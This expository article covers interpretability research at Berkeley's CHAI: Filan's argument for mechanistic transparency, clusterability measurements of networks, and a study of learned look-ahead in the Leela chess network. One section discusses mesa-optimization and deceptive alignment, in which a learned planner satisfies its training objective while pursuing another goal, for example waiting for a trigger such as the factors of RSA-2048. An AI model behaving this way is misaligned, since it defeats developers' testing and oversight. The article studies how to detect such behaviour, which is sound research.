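# Neural network interpretability research at UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI

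## CHAI and its reasons for studying the inside of neural networks

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, with affiliates at several other universities. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, founded it with colleagues in 2016 and directs it. According to its *About* page, CHAI aims to turn AI research toward "provably beneficial systems". Its best-known work concerns machines that start out unsure what people want and learn it from them. One early result was that a robot unsure of human preferences is more likely to let a person switch it off.

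Interpretability, the study of what a trained neural network computes internally and how, is a secondary topic at CHAI. In *Progress Report*, Russell (2023) sorted the center's publications for 2022–23 into five themes, none of which is interpretability: assistance games (in which a machine helps a person whose goals it has to infer), recommender systems, adversarial robustness, multi-agent cooperation and social impacts. Yet Russell also stresses that a trained deep network "performs its task according to unknown principles", which is a problem for a center that wants proofs.

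CHAI's official description of its research has not changed much since. Its *Our Research* page refers to "re-founding AI on provably beneficial principles" and does not mention interpretability. Individual members do work on it, though. CHAI's list of mentors for its interns includes Julian Yocum, who studies what networks learn and how, and Raj Movva, who uses interpretability methods to draw scientific hypotheses from medical data.

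A paper counts here as CHAI's if at least one author lists CHAI or Russell's Berkeley group as an affiliation. Two lines of such work stand out. The first concerns whether networks divide into separate parts. Its central paper, *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021), has four Berkeley authors (Daniel Filan, Cody Wild, Andrew Critch and Russell), plus Stephen Casper of Harvard and Shlomi Hod of Boston University. Casper had worked on the subject as a CHAI intern (CHAI, *Summer 2020 Interns*, 2020). The second is a 2024 study of look-ahead in a chess network, led by Erik Jenner, who was a CHAI intern in 2021 (CHAI, 2021) and later began a PhD under Russell.

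Jenner has since left. He joined Google DeepMind's AGI Safety & Alignment team in February 2025, according to the *Erik Jenner* page of MATS, a mentoring program for AI safety researchers. CHAI's *Our People* page lists Filan as a research manager at MATS, but it still lists Jenner as a student, so Filan's entry may also be out of date.

### How a network works, and how to look inside one

A neural network does a lot of simple arithmetic. In a toy case adapted from a maze example in Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a robot looks at an object and decides whether to walk up to it. Its designers reward it for reaching doors. Its network receives two inputs. The first is 1 if the object is red, the second is 1 if it is a door, and each is otherwise 0.

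The inputs feed into two *neurons*, units that each compute one number. A neuron multiplies every input by a *weight*, a number fixed by training, and adds up the products. Usually it then applies a further step, such as replacing negative sums with zero. The result is the neuron's *activation*, which can change with each new object, while the weights stay the same. Suppose the first neuron has weight 1 on "red" and 0 on "door", so its activation tracks redness, and the second has weight 0 on "red" and 1 on "door", so its activation tracks doors. Neurons at the same stage make up a *layer*. An output neuron then computes a score from the two activations using its own weights, and the robot walks up to the object if the score is high.

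Now suppose that every door in the training data is red and nothing else is. Training could produce two different networks. Network A has an output weight of 2 on the red neuron and 0 on the door neuron, and network B has these weights reversed.

| Object | In training? | Score, network A | Score, network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red door | yes | 2 | 2 |
| Gray wall | yes | 0 | 0 |
| Blue door | no | 0 | 2 |
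| Red vase | no | 2 | 0 |

Tests on the training mazes alone cannot tell the two apart. Someone could distinguish them by reading the weights, but only because there are so few. In a *fully connected* network, every neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer. Even the small ones that Filan and colleagues trained, with 256 neurons per hidden layer, have 65,536 weights between one hidden layer and the next.

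So researchers use other tools. *Ablation* means removing or zeroing a component to see how the output changes. Zeroing the red neuron lowers network A's score for a red door from 2 to 0 but leaves network B's at 2. A *probe* is a small model that researchers train to read a specified piece of information from a network's activations. A probe trained on a mix of doors and vases in various colors to report whether the object is a door will succeed on both networks, because both have a neuron that tracks doors, even though network A's output doesn't depend on that neuron at all. A successful probe is therefore evidence that information is present, but researchers need something like ablation to find out whether the network uses it.

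Real networks can have more elaborate designs. A *convolutional network*, the classic design for images, applies the same small grid of weights at every spot in the picture. The output is a map, called a channel, of where some pattern occurs. If the robot had a camera, for example, one channel might be active wherever the picture contains red. Filan and colleagues treat each channel as one neuron.

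Language models and the chess network in Jenner's study are *transformers*. A transformer divides its input into positions, one for each fragment of text or each square of the board. For every position it keeps a list of numbers, the *residual stream*, and each layer reads this list and adds its results to it. *Attention heads* move information between positions. For a given position, a head computes how much to draw on each of the others and brings over a transformed copy of their information. If the robot's network had one position per object in the room, a head could carry "this is a door" from the door's position to the position where the network computes which direction to move. Researchers can ablate a head, or probe the residual stream at a single position, much as they would with the two neurons above.

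### Filan's case for understanding the mechanism

Filan wrote about "mechanistic transparency" while a PhD student of Russell's, in a post that CHAI's *Daniel Filan Posts on Mechanistic Transparency for Machine Learning* (2018) announced. The ambition, as *One Way to Think About ML Transparency* describes it, is a procedure that takes in a trained network and returns pseudocode, a readable outline of the algorithm that the network runs. The same post proposes a rough standard for understanding an algorithm: after a few hours of study, could a person carry it out with a pen and blank paper? With a textbook search algorithm the answer is yes, if slowly. With a pile of weight matrices it is no. (Most people now call this kind of work mechanistic interpretability; the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) sets it apart from other approaches by its "causal bottom-up perspective".)

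Filan's *An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment* (2020) presents the alignment argument. Filan writes that most alignment researchers have a blueprint for building a safe system. Filan has none, and would rather understand the systems that other people build so that dangerous ones are never deployed. This approach differs from that of the rest of CHAI, whose main program is a blueprint of this kind.

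Filan expects developers to train powerful systems largely on simulated situations, but simulations leave things out. Some situations are too complicated to simulate; Filan's example is everything that the CEO of Amazon might encounter. Others depend on the system itself, because once it is running, people will change the world around it by learning from its predictions or trying to exploit it. A few things cannot appear in training at all. In 2020, for example, nobody could show a network the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers had published as a challenge, but somebody will find them one day. A network with an unwanted planner inside could behave well until it saw those factors and then behave differently.

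If that is right, good behavior in tests does not settle how a system will behave elsewhere, and developers have to examine its mechanism before they deploy it. Filan wants them to learn whether the system could cause human extinction and whether it might try. The plan relies on developers' self-interest, since they would suffer from a catastrophe along with everyone else. It also requires the inspection method to be an algorithm that people already trust, which rules out using another machine-learning system unless someone has made that one transparent first. Developers also need definitions of terms like "agent" and "preference" that they can apply before the system runs. Defining an agent as something whose behavior one can best predict by assuming it has a goal would not work, because developers would have to run the system and observe it to apply that definition.

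The premise about testing looks solid. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) also argues that two networks can do equally well on the training data but compute their answers in essentially different ways, and so generalize differently. That is a position paper, but CHAI has a real example. Researchers from the center and elsewhere beat superhuman Go programs with what Russell calls "a silly strategy that no human would fall for". The programs' superhuman play against ordinary opponents had not exposed this weakness. But the team found it by training an opponent to attack a program, without first working out how that program worked, so harsher testing can evidently serve part of the purpose that Filan gives to transparency.

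The main objection is cost. A critic in the discussion under Filan's post agreed that analyzing networks is useful but found mechanistic transparency "incredibly difficult to achieve". Chris Olah and colleagues had by then spent several years on a single image classifier and were perhaps close to understanding it. The critic roughly estimated that training such a classifier would cost $50, while understanding it would take ten person-years, or $2.5 million, which is 50,000 times as much. Systems that outperform people would be even harder to understand, since people may have no ready concepts for what those systems compute. Handing the work to another AI system would be the obvious way to save money, but it conflicts with Filan's own condition about trusted methods.

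Filan thought the first such effort was a poor guide to how much work later ones would take, since they would start from its lessons. No single person has to understand everything, either. A laptop's makers each understand some of its parts, and together they understand it well enough. But this only helps if a network has parts. The critic granted that the work might grow only in proportion to size in a neatly modular network, but expected it to grow faster because people may fail to spot modules even where they exist. Filan accepted the point and gave it as the reason for studying how to make networks modular and how to find their modules. Filan and colleagues give the same reason in print, writing that people can inspect a modular system one module at a time and then combine what they learn.

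Judging from this exchange, a reliable verdict on an arbitrary powerful network does not seem close. Filan also concedes that some of the necessary information may be impossible to extract in any feasible amount of time. The critic rated laws, safety benchmarks and confinement as more likely ways to prevent a catastrophe. The cost objection is weaker against more modest uses. For example, the critic suggested training a small system in some environment and then checking whether it has learned a particular kind of thinking that its developers want to forbid.

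### The worry about learned optimization

Planning toward a goal of its own is an obvious candidate for that kind of check. Hubinger and colleagues gave the concern its standard form, in work that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute supported. Joar Skalse, one of Hubinger's four co-authors, joined CHAI as a collaborator in 2021. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective it represents explicitly. The definition depends on the system's internal structure. A bottle cap dependably keeps water in a bottle, but the person who designed it did the optimizing. An ordinary image classifier is similar, since training has optimized it but it runs no search of its own.

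*Learned optimization*, also called mesa-optimization, occurs when training produces a network that runs such a search. Training is itself a search, through possible settings of the weights, and it can settle on a planner simply because planning helps with the task, even if nobody intended it. There are then two objectives. The programmers wrote the first and used it to score the network. The network uses the second, which the programmers do not specify, to score its plans.

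In the original maze example, the written objective gives a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. As long as all the doors are red, "1 for reaching something red" fits the training record equally well, and a planner could learn either objective. Hubinger and colleagues call the gap between the written objective and the network's own objective the *inner alignment problem*. The *outer alignment problem* is the gap between the written objective and what the programmers actually want. CHAI's main line of work, on learning what people want, concerns the outer problem, and even a complete solution to that problem would not solve the inner one.

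Network A also heads for red things, though it contains no search. A planner is more worrying because it is more competent. Network A can only score whatever is in front of it, but a planner with the goal of reaching red things could find its way through mazes unlike any it had trained on and arrive at the wrong object. In what Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment, the planner models the written objective and satisfies it during training as a means to some other end. Filan's network that waits for the factors of RSA-2048 would be such a planner.

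How seriously to take this depends on whether training produces such planners, and in 2019 there was little evidence that it did. The paper's concrete example of a planning network is TreeQN, but its designers built in the tree search. The other illustration is evolution, which selected for reproduction and produced human brains, yet some people plan not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues write that they do not expect this analogy "to live up to intense scrutiny".

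A deeper difficulty with the concept of learned optimization is that a real network may contain no distinct objective and search process, only many heuristics that sometimes resemble planning. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, but they acknowledge in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for the danger they have in mind. Filan lists "optimization" among the terms that still lack a satisfactory computational definition, so a researcher looking for learned optimization might not be able to tell whether they had found it.

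If being an optimizer depends on a network's internal structure, then interpretability is the right tool for detecting it. The best available approach is to look for parts of planning that are easier to define than the whole. Jenner and colleagues chose one for their chess study, which tested whether a network that chooses moves represents later moves and uses them in the choice.

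## Measuring whether networks divide into separate parts

Filan's hope of making transparency practical depends on networks having parts that people can study one at a time. Nobody designs such parts into an ordinary network, because training adjusts all the weights together. To find out whether they appear anyway, Filan and colleagues measured *clusterability*, which is how well a network's neurons can be split into groups with strong connections inside and weak connections between them. The measurement uses only the weights, so it doesn't require data or running the network.

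### Scoring a split

The first step is to represent the network as a graph. Each neuron is a point, including the inputs and outputs, and edges connect neurons in neighboring layers. An edge's strength is the absolute value of the weight between its two neurons. In a convolutional network, each point is a channel, and an edge's strength is the sum of the absolute values of the weights between its two channels.

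A score called *n-cut* (normalized cut) then rates any division of the points into groups. A neuron's *degree* is the total strength of its edges. For each group, one divides the strength of the edges that leave the group by the summed degrees of its members, and n-cut is the total over all groups:

n-cut = Σ (edge strength leaving group *i*) / (total degree of group *i*)

A lower n-cut means a more clusterable network. For example, a small network might have two inputs, *a* and *c*, and two hidden neurons, *b* and *d*, with weights *ab* = 3, *cd* = 3, *ad* = 1 and *cb* = 1. Each of the four nodes has degree 4. If *a* and *b* form one group and *c* and *d* the other, the edges *ad* and *cb* cross the boundary, with total weight 2. Each group has a total degree of 8, so n-cut is 2/8 + 2/8 = 0.50, and no other two-way split has a lower n-cut. Dividing n-cut by the number of groups gives the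 average share of a group's edge weight that leaves the group, which here is a quarter.

Real networks have too many possible splits to try them all, so Filan and colleagues use *spectral clustering*, an approximate method for finding a good one. Let *A* be the table of edge strengths and *D* the table with the degrees on its diagonal. The algorithm computes the normalized Laplacian, *D*⁻¹(*D* − *A*), and takes its eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector assigns a number to every neuron, and strongly connected neurons tend to get similar numbers. In the example, the first eigenvector gives all four points the same number, so it doesn't separate them, but the second gives +1 to *a* and *b* and −1 to *c* and *d*. To find *k* groups, the algorithm uses *k* eigenvectors as coordinates for the neurons and then groups them with *k*-means, a standard clustering method. Most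 of the experiments used 12 groups.

A low n-cut may not mean much by itself, since any network with unequal weights will have a fairly good split by chance. Filan and colleagues therefore compared each network with copies whose weights they had shuffled at random within each layer. One shuffle of the example gives *ab* = 3, *ad* = 3, *cb* = 1 and *cd* = 1. Now *a* has strong ties to both hidden neurons, and the best split scores 4/10 + 4/6, or about 1.07. Two of the six possible arrangements of these weights still score 0.50, so a network this small could never pass the test. The researchers made 50 shuffled copies of most networks and counted how many had a lower n-cut than the original.

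### Which networks beat their shuffles

Most of the fully connected networks learned to recognize handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) or items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). Many were pruned, meaning that a last phase of training removed 90% of the weights. Some used dropout, which turns off random neurons during training. Others used L1 regularization, which penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values. The larger convolutional networks, which used the VGG design, sorted the small color photos of CIFAR-10 into ten classes.

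| Network | Mean n-cut | Mean n-cut of shuffles | Beat all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected, pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Same, with dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Same, with L1 | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| Digits, small convolutional, pruned | 10.46 | 10.03 | 0 of 5 |
| Photos, VGG with dropout, not pruned | 8.84 | 8.28 | 0 of 5 |
| Photos, VGG with dropout, pruned | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |

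So clusterability beyond chance is common but depends a lot on the network's design and training method. Dropout unexpectedly made networks more clusterable. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), the group's first paper on the subject, pointed out that one might expect the opposite, since dropout discourages a neuron from relying on a few others.

Even networks with good scores have strong connections between their groups. An n-cut of 8.35 over 12 groups means that about 70% of a typical group's edge strength leaves the group, compared with 77% for the shuffled copies and about 86% for untrained networks. The 2020 paper calls its trained networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense", which seems right.

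The score can also be unreliable. L1 regularization leaves a few large weights among many tiny ones, and shuffled copies of such a network probably fall into nearly disconnected pieces, which would explain the 2.72. With L2 regularization, which penalizes squared weights, small clumps of neurons sometimes became disconnected from the rest of the network, and n-cut dropped almost to zero. Filan and colleagues thought these values were misleading, so they retrained until they got a network without the problem. When they used two groups instead of 12, none of the 40 pruned networks they tested beat its shuffled copies, though nearly all did with four, seven or ten groups. That may be because a two-way split can separate early layers from late ones, a division that shuffling within layers leaves intact.

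Six networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photos, each scored lower than at least 99 of their 100 shuffled copies. VGG-16 scored 7.80, compared with 8.21 for its shuffled copies. ResNet-50 scored 4.125, compared with 4.185, a difference of about 1.4% that is statistically clear only because the shuffled copies barely differed from one another.

### Why training produces clusters

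Clusters seem to come with learning, even when the network learns only an arbitrary list, and not just as a side effect of the training procedure. Filan and colleagues tested this by training networks on images of random noise with random labels. Given 60,000 images, the networks learned nothing, and after pruning they scored 9.34 against 9.33 for their shuffles. Given only 3,000 images and more passes through them, the networks trained without dropout memorized every label, and all ten were more clustered than all their shuffles (8.75 against 9.15 on average).

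Pruning could still explain the result if it left a clusterable pattern of connections. To check, the researchers shuffled only the weights that survived pruning, which kept the pattern the same. The trained networks were still more clusterable than the shuffled copies, so the sizes of the weights matter too.

They first suspected that networks are clusterable because different regions handle different kinds of input. If so, a network trained on a mixture of two datasets should be more clusterable than a network trained on either one. They mixed the digits with pictures of vertical lines, which the network had to count. Without dropout, n-cut was 8.88 for digits, 7.36 for lines, and 7.96 or 8.26 for the mixture, depending on whether the two datasets shared labels. The mixtures fell in between, contrary to the prediction. The line pictures are rather artificial, so this result doesn't decisively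 refute the idea.

The evidence was better for a second idea, that clusters may form when a task has pieces the network can work on in parallel. Filan and colleagues put two narrowed digits side by side in one image. In one version, the digits were different and the network had to report the last digit of their sum, so it had to read both. In the other, the digits were the same, so reading either one was enough. Pruned networks scored 0.72 below their shuffled versions on the sum task and 0.11 below on the same-digit task. With clothing images, the two gaps were much closer together, at 0.41 and 0.35.

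### Whether the groups do distinct jobs

None of this shows that a group of neurons does anything in particular. In the previous section's example, network A makes its robot approach red things and network B makes its robot approach doors, but their graphs are mirror images and have the same n-cut. Flipping the sign of B's output weight would make its robot avoid doors, and the graph wouldn't change because it uses absolute values.

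Researchers have to run the network to learn about function. The 2020 paper includes a first attempt, on one clothing network that the algorithm had split into ten clusters. The researchers lesioned the group of neurons that a cluster had in a single layer and measured the loss of accuracy. Some groups clearly mattered: lesioning them lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point, and by more than lesioning any of 100 random sets of the same size. Many others were tiny or made little difference. The researchers then lesioned pairs of groups. They reasoned that if lesioning an early group does no further harm once a later group is gone, the early group's information must pass through the later one. This gave them a rough map of which groups feed which, and groups from the same cluster in different layers did appear to feed each other.

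Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, developed this into a general test of *local specialization*, the degree to which particular groups of neurons carry out comprehensible sub-tasks. A computer can't judge what is comprehensible, so they measured two substitutes:

- *Importance* is the drop in test accuracy when researchers lesion the group.
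- *Coherence* is the extent to which the group's neurons respond to related things. One measure uses *feature visualization*, in which an optimizer adjusts an image until it excites the group as strongly as possible. If a single image can excite the whole group, its neurons probably detect related features. Other measures look for class selectivity, for instance by checking whether a lesion hurts some classes much more than others.

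Hod and colleagues grouped neurons either by their weights, as before, or by how their activations correlated across many images. They clustered either the whole network at once or one layer at a time. They then compared each group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer and recorded its percentile, where a low percentile means the group is unusually important or coherent. The *Fisher statistic* is the average of −ln(percentile) over all the groups in a network. It would be about 0.98 by chance, and its maximum, if every group ranked ahead of all 19 random groups, would be about 3.7.

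Weight-based groups from the whole network scored 2.13 on importance in the fully connected digit networks and 2.54 in VGG-16 on ImageNet. Results on coherence were more mixed. In the CIFAR-10 VGG, layer-by-layer groups based on activations scored 2.67 on feature visualization, while those based on weights scored only 1.00, about chance. But in VGG-19 on ImageNet the weight-based groups scored higher, at 2.23 to 2.01, and Hod and colleagues saw no clear overall difference between the two methods. The visualization test also favors activation-based groups almost by construction, since neurons with correlated activity should be easy to excite together.

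Class selectivity was mostly absent. In VGG-16, the lesion measure ranged from 0.49 to 0.70, so the groups were less class-specific than random ones. If these groups have sub-tasks, the sub-tasks are probably shared by many classes rather than specific to one, such as recognizing trucks.

Hod and colleagues also report an effect measure, which compares each group with the average of its random rivals and equals 1 when there is no difference. It can disagree with the Fisher statistic. Suppose that three of ten groups outrank all their rivals and the other seven each come 16th out of 20. The Fisher statistic is then about 1.3, well above chance, because the logarithm gives a lot of weight to the three top groups. But the typical group is less important than a random one, so the effect measure could easily fall below 1. Something like this happened in the CIFAR-10 VGG, where the weight-based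 groups from the whole network had a Fisher statistic of 1.50 for importance but an effect measure of 0.68. Hod and colleagues count such a case as a positive result, which is fair if the purpose is to find a few groups worth a closer look, as they describe it. But it is weak support for the idea that the network as a whole divides into working parts.

Redundancy is another worry, because a group of near-duplicate neurons would look coherent without performing any interesting sub-task. Hod and colleagues reply that activation-based clustering should pick up more duplicates than weight-based clustering, yet it did not reliably score higher. They also trained VGGs without dropout or L2 regularization, which should contain fewer duplicates. In these networks, the importance scores of activation-based groups rose a little, but those of weight-based groups fell from 1.50 to 1.27 and from 1.15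 to 0.94. (The visualization scores printed for these networks are identical to the lesion scores, presumably because of a copying error, so they can't be used as evidence.) Redundancy may therefore account for part of the weight-based result.

The best evidence that networks divide into parts with understandable roles comes from a task in which they add two digits shown side by side. When Hod and colleagues clustered the neurons in the first layer of networks trained on this task, almost every group responded mainly to one half of the image. Random groups did so less, but the researchers had designed the task to have two halves.

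### Training networks to be modular

Filan and colleagues tried two methods of strengthening the divisions in a network, which may be only faint after ordinary training. The method that takes less compute changes only the starting weights. It gives each hidden neuron one of ten tags at random, then multiplies weights between neurons with different tags by 0.6 and weights between neurons with the same tag by 4.6. Training then proceeds as usual. Pruned digit networks that started this way ended with an n-cut of 5.75 instead of 8.88, with almost no loss of accuracy. A milder version of the method had little effect in convolutional networks, and after pruning, none of them had a lower n-cut than shuffled versions of the same network.

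The other method adds a training penalty that pushes down the Laplacian's small eigenvalues, which are low when a network is easy to divide. Filan and colleagues tested it on small networks, using shrunken images of digits. After pruning, n-cut fell from 7.11 to 5.51, but test accuracy fell from 93.4% to 89.6%. They call this little loss in accuracy, though the error rate rose by more than half.

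Other groups have since looked for better methods. In *Seeing is Believing*, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) assign each neuron a position in space and penalize long connections, so that modules become visible in a drawing of the network. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extends this method to reinforcement learning, where a network learns by trial and error.

The most direct test of whether modularity helps people understand networks began with a workshop paper, *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability* (Golechha and colleagues, 2024). It reported that penalizing connections between clusters produced clusters with "different, disjoint, and smaller circuits" (a circuit is the part of a network needed for a particular task). A fuller study by an overlapping team, *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (Golechha, Chaudhary and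 colleagues, 2025), was less encouraging. It scores a layer by the share of its squared weights that lies inside clusters, so a higher score here means more separate clusters. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network split into two clusters scored 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a random split. This confirms how entangled the clusters are, but it is consistent with Filan and colleagues' claim that networks are more clusterable than shuffled versions of themselves.

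Golechha and colleagues then trained networks to raise this score, usually with four clusters with arbitrarily chosen members. The networks separated easily, and a small transformer learned modular addition perfectly with completely separate clusters. On CIFAR-10, circuits in ordinary networks had 61% more parameters on average than circuits in the separated networks. The penalty can't have caused this difference just by deleting connections between clusters, since those made up only 1,024 of the network's 271,424 parameters.

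But the clusters were no more specialized. In the modular CIFAR-10 network, one cluster was both necessary and sufficient for recognizing trucks, but arbitrary clusters in the ordinary network also specialized by class. In a version of the language model Gemma trained on chemistry questions, clusters hardly specialized with or without the penalty, and the modular version performed worse. Golechha and colleagues conclude that separate modules "do not yield the interpretability benefits that were expected", though they suggest that they may have looked for sub-tasks at the wrong level of detail. Still, this is a serious problem for the plan of inspecting a network one module at a time, because weak connections between groups make each group easier to study alone but do not give it a recognizable function.

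Penalizing connections may be the wrong approach. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) describes a method that instead acts on how the network uses its neurons, sending each input through only a few groups of them and encouraging different inputs to use different groups. The resulting groups' activations correlate with the class of the input, and accuracy stays close to normal. However, the groups are class-specific by design, and it is unclear whether the method would isolate anything less obvious than a class label.

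### Parts that are not groups of neurons

All these methods assume that a part of a network is a set of neurons. Suppose that one of the robot's two neurons computed redness *plus* doorness and the other computed redness *minus* doorness. Each neuron's activation would depend on both quantities, so no grouping of the neurons could separate the two. They could still be separated along other directions in activation space, because half the sum of the activations is redness and half the difference is doorness.

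Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, show that trained networks can have separate parts that don't correspond to groups of neurons. They studied recurrent networks, which process inputs over time, that had learned 11 cognitive tasks, and picked two tasks with no computation in common. Their index is high if removing one part of the network's activity damages only the first task and removing another part damages only the second. In networks with the tanh activation function, the index was 0.00 for groups of neurons and 0.08 when an algorithm searched for the best grouping. It rose to 0.37 when the researchers allowed parts to be rotated directions in the space of activations, and to 0.47 with more general linear directions. Networks with the softplus activation function scored 0.59 with groups of neurons.

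Saha and colleagues found a similar pattern in image and language models, where content separates from style and grammar from meaning, though in these models they tested only what each part represents, not the effect of removing it. A poor n-cut is therefore not good evidence that a network lacks parts. However, unlike clustering, their method requires someone to name the two functions in advance and supply examples of each. This is easy for grammar and meaning, but a developer checking for an unwanted planner would have no examples if its effects had never appeared in training.

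## Intervening in a chess network to test for look-ahead

Chess offers a way around the shortage of examples. People who write chess programs know what planning involves there, and many positions have a known best line of play, so researchers can say in advance which future moves to look for inside a network. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) used this to study how a strong chess network picks its moves. The network might rely only on heuristics about the current board. For example, it could learn to recognize the shape of a knight attacking two pieces at once, which is often a good move. Earlier research gave some reason to expect this, because it had found that networks of this type tend to add up the results of many shallow computations. Alternatively, the network might use *look-ahead*, which means representing later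 moves and using them to choose the present one.

### The network and the puzzles

The network comes from Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine built on a neural network. The full engine explores many continuations with an external search program that runs the network repeatedly. Jenner and colleagues left out the search and studied only the *policy network* (called Leela from here on), which takes in one board and outputs a probability for every legal move. Any look-ahead has to happen within a single pass through the network. Leela still plays well without search. A bot using a slightly smaller version reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, below the best human players but far above most amateurs.

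Leela is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It has one position for each of the board's 64 squares, so researchers can examine what it stores at g6 or h4. At the end, it scores each move using only the activations at the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands (the *target square*). Jenner and colleagues guessed that Leela also stores information about *future* moves on the squares involved in those moves.

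Human players judge many positions without calculating, so the team needed positions that are hard to judge by heuristics. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move. They kept a puzzle only if Leela gave every move the solver has to make at least 50% probability, while a far smaller network, with 390,000 parameters, gave each of those moves at most 10%. The small network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, because several plausible replies would leave no single follow-up to look for. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

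In the paper's main example, White moves a knight to g6, and Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn. White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. Counting each player's turn as one move, the rook move is the third. Giving up the knight is pointless without the rook move, so a network that uses look-ahead here should represent the rook's arrival on h4 before it moves the knight.

### Swapping activations between boards

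Jenner and colleagues measured the effect of their interventions in *log odds*. If Leela assigns probability *p* to a move, the move's log odds are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is 0 at 50%. A drop of 1.88 divides the odds by about 6.6, which lowers a move's probability from 50% to 13%, or from 90% to 58%.

Their main tool was *activation patching*, which replaces an activation with the one from a different input to test whether the output depends on it. They ran Leela on the original board and on a slightly altered one. Then they ran it on the original again, substituting the altered board's activations at one square in one layer. If the log odds of the knight move fall, the replaced activations held information Leela needed.

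The altered board has to be chosen carefully, because a change such as an extra black pawn attacking the target square may spoil a move for a reason that any heuristic could detect. The team wanted alterations that would affect Leela's choice of move but have little effect on the small network, a weaker player. They generated a few hundred small alterations of each board by adding or removing a pawn or moving some other piece. They kept those that cut Leela's probability for the right move below 10% but lowered the small network's log odds by no more than 0.2, then picked the one that changed the small network's output least.

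In the example, the alteration is on h6. Patching h6 does the most damage in the early layers because the two boards differ there. In the late layers, g6 matters most because Leela computes the knight move's score partly from that square. But in the middle layers the most important square is h4, which White doesn't move to until the next turn. Over all the puzzles, patching the third move's target square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average. Patching the most damaging of the other 61 squares in each puzzle lowered them by an average of only 0.55, equivalent to a drop in probability from 50% to 37%, for example.

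This is causal evidence, since the researchers intervened in the network and its output changed. But h4 could matter for some reason other than that the rook will land there. The comparison with the worst of 61 squares makes that unlikely, though it can't rule it out. Oddly, the squares of the opponent's reply have no similar effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious to matter, or that hiding the opponent's best answer doesn't make the first move look any worse.

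### Following the information through attention heads

If Leela uses what it stores at h4, that information has to reach g6. Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each of the network's 360 attention heads in turn, and L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12) stood out. Each head has 4,096 entries, one for every pair of squares, that set how much one square draws on the other. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest entry in L12H12 was the one that carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's (h4 to g6 in the example).

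Setting this one entry to zero lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, which is equivalent to its probability falling from 50% to below 18%. That is a small minority of puzzles, but the intervention changes only one of the network's roughly 1.5 million attention entries. Zeroing all 4,095 other entries in the head had a much smaller effect. The entry's location also fits the patching results, in which the third move's target is important around layers 10 and 11 and the first move's target becomes more important after layer 12.

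Other heads follow the way the pieces move. In a "knight head", a square draws mainly on the squares a knight's move away. The team found 22 of these by inspection, along with 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads. Leela may use the rook heads to work out what a rook could attack from h4. One can test this by blocking all information that leaves h4 through the rook heads, except what goes to d4, where the rook starts. Leela can then still represent the rook move but should miss its consequences.

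Interventions like this lowered the log odds of the right move by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. That figure covers only puzzles whose best line continues past the third move, so it excludes the checkmate example. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect. These heads probably do simpler jobs too, and some of the drop may come from disrupting those. Still, it isn't clear why a heuristic that only looks at the current board would depend on rook moves from a square where no rook stands.

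### Reading out the third move

The interventions suggest that Leela uses information about the third move, but not that anyone could tell from its activations which move that is. For this, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe. Given the first move's target square, it scores every square *y* as a possible target for the third move:

Pr(third move lands on *y*) = softmax[(*U* *h*ᵧ) · (*V* *h*₁)]

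Here *h*ᵧ is the list of 768 activations at square *y*, and *h*₁ is the list at the first move's target. The probe learns the matrices *U* and *V*, which shorten each list to 32 numbers. The dot product of the two shortened lists is the score for square *y*, and the softmax function converts the scores of all the squares into probabilities. The probe is called *bilinear* because the score is linear in each of the two lists. The team based the design on L12H12, which computes its attention entries in much the same way.

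On puzzles it had not trained on, the probe identified the third move's target square from the activations after layer 12 with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe was only 15% accurate on a copy of Leela with random weights, so the probe wasn't computing the move by itself.

Like all probe evidence, this is correlational and doesn't show whether Leela uses the information. Jenner told Filan, in *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, that the finding would be unclear with the probe alone. The interventions show that Leela uses something, but it takes an argument to connect it with future moves. The two kinds of evidence are therefore much stronger together than either is alone.

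The evidence for look-ahead would be stronger if researchers could write a different future move into the activations and make Leela switch to a first move that prepares for it. Jenner had no such result. Subtracting the probe's direction from the activations often hurt Leela's play, but random changes did similar harm.

### How far the finding extends

The filtered puzzles differ from the original set in more than difficulty. In 83% of them, the first two moves land on the same square, as when the pawn takes the knight on g6, compared with 47% before filtering. In the other 17%, the effects are generally much weaker, and the single entry in L12H12 matters less than the head's other 4,095 entries combined. Jenner told Filan that some puzzles in the filtered set show no effect at all, which is a fair reason for doubt. Jenner guessed that look-ahead is always running to some extent, but that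 heuristics often determine the move without it.

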